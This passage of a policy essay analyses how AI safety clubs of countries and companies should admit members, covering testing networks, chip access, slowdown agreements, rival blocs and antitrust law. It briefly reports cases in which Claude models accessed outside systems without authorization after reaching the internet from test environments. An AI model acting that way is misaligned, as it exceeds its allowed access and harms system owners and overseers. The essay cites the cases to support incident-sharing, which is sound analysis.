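Privileged access to chips or models has the opposite effect on outsiders, who fall behind the members. This resembles Yi's joint ventures, in which the excluded firm would like to join but the members refuse. A club that mainly offers access cannot justify excluding others by citing free-riding, because outsiders cannot free-ride on chips that members keep for themselves.

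Shared testing is closer to a public good, at least when members publish the results. Members are tempted to free-ride by withholding their own results, because a company that admits to a dangerous failure bears the embarrassment while its competitors learn from the mistake.

### What keeps the club small

The Paris Call has no admission barrier, but two of the most important countries and two of the largest AI companies have not signed it. As with a single climate treaty, some players would rather stay out, and giving members the right to refuse applicants would not have brought them in.

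Pax Silica attracts more interest. Jewish Insider describes officials from at least two dozen countries coming to its June summit seeking partnerships and investment. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as participants. India, which was not a founder, signed the San Francisco Declaration eleven months after the launch. So the right to refuse applicants matters most for clubs that offer scarce technology. Members of these clubs also gain the most from keeping others out.

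Free entry could unsettle an AI club only in special circumstances. In the pollution example, open membership broke up the trio because a member could leave it to join the lone country. That example assumes each country belongs to one coalition at a time, but AI groupings overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord, and Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration. A country that joins a new group without leaving its old one does not weaken the old one. Refusing entry would be easier to justify if two clubs made members choose between them, for instance by each forbidding its members to share technology with the other.

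### Whether the club can do without those it leaves out

A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a climate coalition achieves something even if a large polluter stays out. With AI, the danger may come mainly from the least careful developer. If so, a coalition's benefit depends on how much restraint that developer shows, even if it isn't a member.

Suppose the benefit in the four-country example depends on four times the smallest restraint instead of total restraint. If all four countries hold back equally, their payoffs are the same as before. But if the fourth country takes the danger less seriously and values the benefit at a quarter of what the others do, it chooses a restraint of only 1 when acting alone. The other three then have no reason to do more than 1 either, because extra restraint would achieve nothing. Each of those three gets 3.5, the same as when all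 four acted alone in the original example.

If the three persuaded the fourth country to join them and all four held back by 4, each of the three would get 8. The three would gain 13.5 in total and the fourth would lose 4.5, so the three could pay the fourth enough to leave all four better off. A small club is useless in this example unless it can bring in the fourth country.

Advocates of small clubs can reply that leaders can slow down to make time for safety work even if nobody else joins. For illustration, if members are eight months ahead and outsiders keep up their pace, a full pause uses up the lead in eight months, and working at half speed uses it up in sixteen. If, in the same example, half of outsiders' progress came from copying members' models, a full pause could also last sixteen months, since there would be nothing new to copy. When that time runs out, the members must bring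 in the others, accept losing their lead or speed up again.

A club that controls chips needs the suppliers as members. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. Both may restrict transfers under their own laws, but an agreement to stop leaks is weaker if it does not bind the places that hold much of the technology.

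No single laboratory is essential to a testing network in this way. Each additional laboratory can find flaws that the others missed, and the network is still useful if a few don't join.

### Whether members would keep their word

Neither the Paris Call nor the Pax Silica declaration has a clause on leaving or dissolution, and the White House Accord is voluntary. If a country or company left any of them, the others would decide then how to respond. In their current form, these groupings therefore cannot rely on the stability that dissolution on exit provides in the models.

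A future slowdown agreement could include such a clause. The main doubt about climate coalitions was whether the remaining members would stop cooperating, since doing so would harm them. That doubt is smaller if the danger comes from the least careful developer. Once one member races ahead, the others gain little from holding back, so they would probably speed up with or without the clause.

But a threat that takes effect so easily is also risky. A country that leaves a treaty usually gives notice, whereas a developer that breaks a slowdown may keep training in secret, and the others have to decide whether their suspicions are right. If they react to a false alarm, they start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and if they ignore a real violation, the threat loses credibility. Trustworthy monitoring may therefore matter more than the exact exit rule. The Paris signatories seem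 to have noticed this problem, since the Dutch version of their declaration adds verification to the urgent priorities listed in the Canadian version.

Founders who promise to refuse applicants may still admit a country that adds little to safety because it offers money, minerals or political support. Pax Silica's growth shows that its founders want more partners, but they have published nothing that would let an observer predict whom they will refuse.

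### What members look for in an applicant

The Pax Silica signatories want reliable partners committed to fair market practices. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the purpose as competing with China over AI supply chains. These are ordinary aims for an economic alliance, but if the signatories later used the same list of members for a safety agreement, they would be choosing partners by political alignment and supply-chain value.

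Davis's research suggests that vague criteria such as trust make it easy to admit friends and keep rivals waiting. Bean defends Pax Silica but reports complaints that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada attended the founding summit as a guest and later signed the Paris Call, so its absence is probably not due to a lack of interest in AI cooperation.

Safety and rivalry are hard to separate completely as reasons for excluding a government. One that would use advanced models for cyberattacks is a military rival and also a poor candidate for access on safety grounds. A more useful test of a club's motives is whether its members would admit a rival that met strict safety standards, or expel a friend that did not. No current grouping has published a rule that commits it to either.

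Companies face the same temptation. A member voting on whether to admit a competitor knows that the competitor would gain from shared methods or from the reputation that membership brings, and the member can easily find a safety reason to delay admission.

### Different rules for different activities

The five conditions hold to different degrees for testing, access and slowdowns, so a single admission rule is unlikely to suit all three.

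Testing results and incident alerts usually become more useful as more people receive them. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization after reaching the internet from test environments. Owners of such systems need a warning whether or not they belong to a club. This points to open membership, provided that participants report their own failures as well as read about others'.

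Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10 percent with five members and 38 percent with 24. An open network can limit this risk without restricting membership by sharing sensitive findings only with the few members who need them to fix the problem.

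There is also a case for withholding some information about capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The model has no coalitions, and real developers learn a lot about each other anyway, but it suggests that alerts should concentrate on what went wrong and how to fix it.

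Clubs that share access to chips or models need to be more selective. Open membership would give dangerous technology to anyone who asked, so members need a way to refuse applicants. They can admit applicants more freely to services they can later withdraw. A supplier can cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet, but it cannot take back a copied model, and chips already in another country are hard to recover.

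The main problem for members of a slowdown agreement is getting the leading developers to join. The agreement could be open to everyone but take effect only once participants controlled a certain share of the computing power used for frontier training, so that early signatories wouldn't have to hold back while their closest competitors carried on. The Montreal Protocol used a similar threshold for the chemicals it controlled. The computing share must be high enough to require the participation of every developer that could undermine the slowdown, which gives each of them some power to hold out for better terms.

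| Activity | Effect on outsiders | Effect of a new member on existing ones | Rule that seems to fit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident alerts | They gain if members publish | Usually helpful, except for secrets | Open, with restricted handling of dangerous findings |
| Access to chips or models | They fall behind | Less scarce technology and a smaller lead for each | Selective, with published criteria |
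| Slowdown in training | They are safer and can catch up | Helpful, above all if the newcomer is a leading developer | Open, with a minimum share of leading developers |

### How a package deal can shut countries out

A club that combines these activities may exclude a country from all of them because its members want to keep that country out of one. Suppose three countries run a testing network and an access club. Each participant's test reports are worth 1 to every other participant, and the network keeps them private. Access is worth 7 to each country when three have it and 4 when four do.

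If the testing network and access are separate, the three members admit a fourth country to the network, because each gains 1 from its reports, but refuse it access, because each would lose 3. If countries can only join both or neither, admitting the fourth would leave each member worse off by 2, so they refuse. Each of the three then loses the fourth country's reports, and the fourth loses the reports of all three. Combining the two therefore loses 6 units of value, even though no country had a reason to withhold its reports.

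The case for combining access with a slowdown is better, because the leading outsider needs a reason to join. In the earlier mixed-benefit example, members refused the fourth country when its entry cut the value of their private benefit from 7 to 4. With the rivalry added above, they would accept it, because each would lose 3 in access but gain 4.44 from the fourth country's slowdown. The fourth country's payoff would also rise, from 10.67 to 12. If its entry cut the value of access by 5, the members would refuse it to protect their technology, and the slowdown would have one fewer participant.

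O'Keefe's plan depends on a bargain of this kind, since members receive benefits in return for regulating AI. Whether it leads to a broad agreement depends on how much the founders value their technological lead relative to how much they fear an unrestrained competitor. If they value the lead more, they will be tempted to keep the benefits for themselves, and they will be least willing to share them with the countries whose restraint they need most.

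### A club without China, and two rival clubs

The United States and its allies already trade and share intelligence, so they could probably reach an agreement faster without China. A small group can also set stricter rules than a large one, and Downs and his co-authors would expect it to keep those rules as it expanded. If the group controls access to chips, excluding China is much of its purpose.

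Invitation-only membership is a serious weakness in a club meant to slow AI development. If the four-country example is any guide, a club of everyone except China would leave China with no wish to join, like the outsider in {3,1}, where three countries form a coalition and one stays out. The members would have to offer China a benefit or threaten it with a penalty. Chip restrictions could serve either purpose, but only if the members were willing to lift them once China accepted the limits.

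China could also form a club of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which the government hoped to base in Shanghai. Chinese state media already present the US-led grouping as hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the grouping's participants an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain.

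In the pollution example, two rival clubs of two countries each, {2,2}, give every country 6, and merging them would give every country 8. Neither pair can do better by refusing to merge, because there is no other coalition to free-ride on. Two blocs of similar size may therefore reach a joint agreement more easily than a large club and a single outsider would. The agreement will hold only if each bloc can keep its own members, since any one country could still gain 1.5 by leaving the merged coalition on its own.

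Rivalry makes this hopeful reading less certain. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger increases with both the enmity between teams and the number of teams. Combining many developers into two blocs might reduce the number of competitors but make them more hostile to each other, so the overall danger could rise or fall.

The blocs could warn each other of accidents without agreeing about technology. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between their navies. Neither had to admit the other to its alliance or share its ship designs. A common alert system for AI would be similarly limited, and much easier to achieve than the US–Chinese limits on training that Scher and colleagues propose.

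### Open entry on published conditions

A club can be selective without giving members a vote on each applicant. It publishes its conditions, an independent body checks whether applicants meet them, and anyone who passes gets in. This is open membership with an entry requirement, and the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues is an example. Because no member's consent is necessary, no member can trade its vote for favors or delay a competitor's entry for reasons unrelated to the conditions.

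Published conditions would also tell outsiders what they must do. A government that knows it must limit large training runs and allow inspections to get chips can judge whether the trade is worthwhile. If it is told only to become a "trusted partner", it cannot be sure that any reform will be enough, so it has less reason to start. Strict conditions can screen applicants too, as they do at the WTO, because a government that plans to cheat has more to fear from inspections.

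The founders still write the membership conditions, and they could write them so that only their allies qualify. A safety-testing requirement is open to any country, but requiring members to belong to a particular military alliance would in effect keep membership by invitation. The certifying body needs enough independence to pass a rival and fail a founder, and enough access to secret facilities to judge whether a country meets the conditions. Governments have rarely given international inspectors that much independence and access.

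Even a fair test may admit a country that behaves well only until it has the technology. This is the best argument for letting founders keep some discretion over access that members cannot later withdraw. A newcomer that later behaves badly does much less damage where membership covers only published test results, incident alerts and participation in a slowdown, so founders lose little there by giving up their right to refuse it.

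### Clubs of companies and antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down face a legal problem that governments do not, because a slowdown has the same structure as the price cartel that d'Aspremont and colleagues analysed, in which members hold back output and outsiders gain. The companies may be trying to prevent a disaster, but their customers still wait longer for new products.

Those customers could sue the companies for making an illegal agreement among competitors, and might even cite executives' public support for a slowdown as evidence.

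Since a 1961 case about railroad lobbying, the US Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy, even one that would reduce competition. Executives who call for a legal slowdown can rely on that protection, but companies that privately agree to delay their models have a much weaker position. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would endanger public safety.

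Official encouragement does not solve the problem either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices. The Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The president's signature on the White House Accord would therefore be a doubtful defence if the companies went beyond safety standards and used their regular meetings to agree on when to release models.

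Antitrust law also limits how a company club can choose its members. In 1945, the Supreme Court upheld an order against rules of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers. Under these rules, members shared news with one another, withheld it from non-members and could make it hard for their direct competitors to join. An AI club that gave members valuable testing tools and let them block competitors would invite the same complaint. So would an agreement to cut off a company for leaving, which is one of the few punishments a company club could threaten.

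Under these limits, companies can publish test methods and warn everyone about a dangerous flaw at fairly low legal risk. Sharing technology with selected competitors is riskier, and a private agreement to slow training is riskier still.

A government could avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown. Every developer in the country would have to comply, including those that would never have joined a voluntary club, and the companies would not need an admission rule. The order would not bind developers abroad, so governments would face the membership question again when they negotiated with one another.
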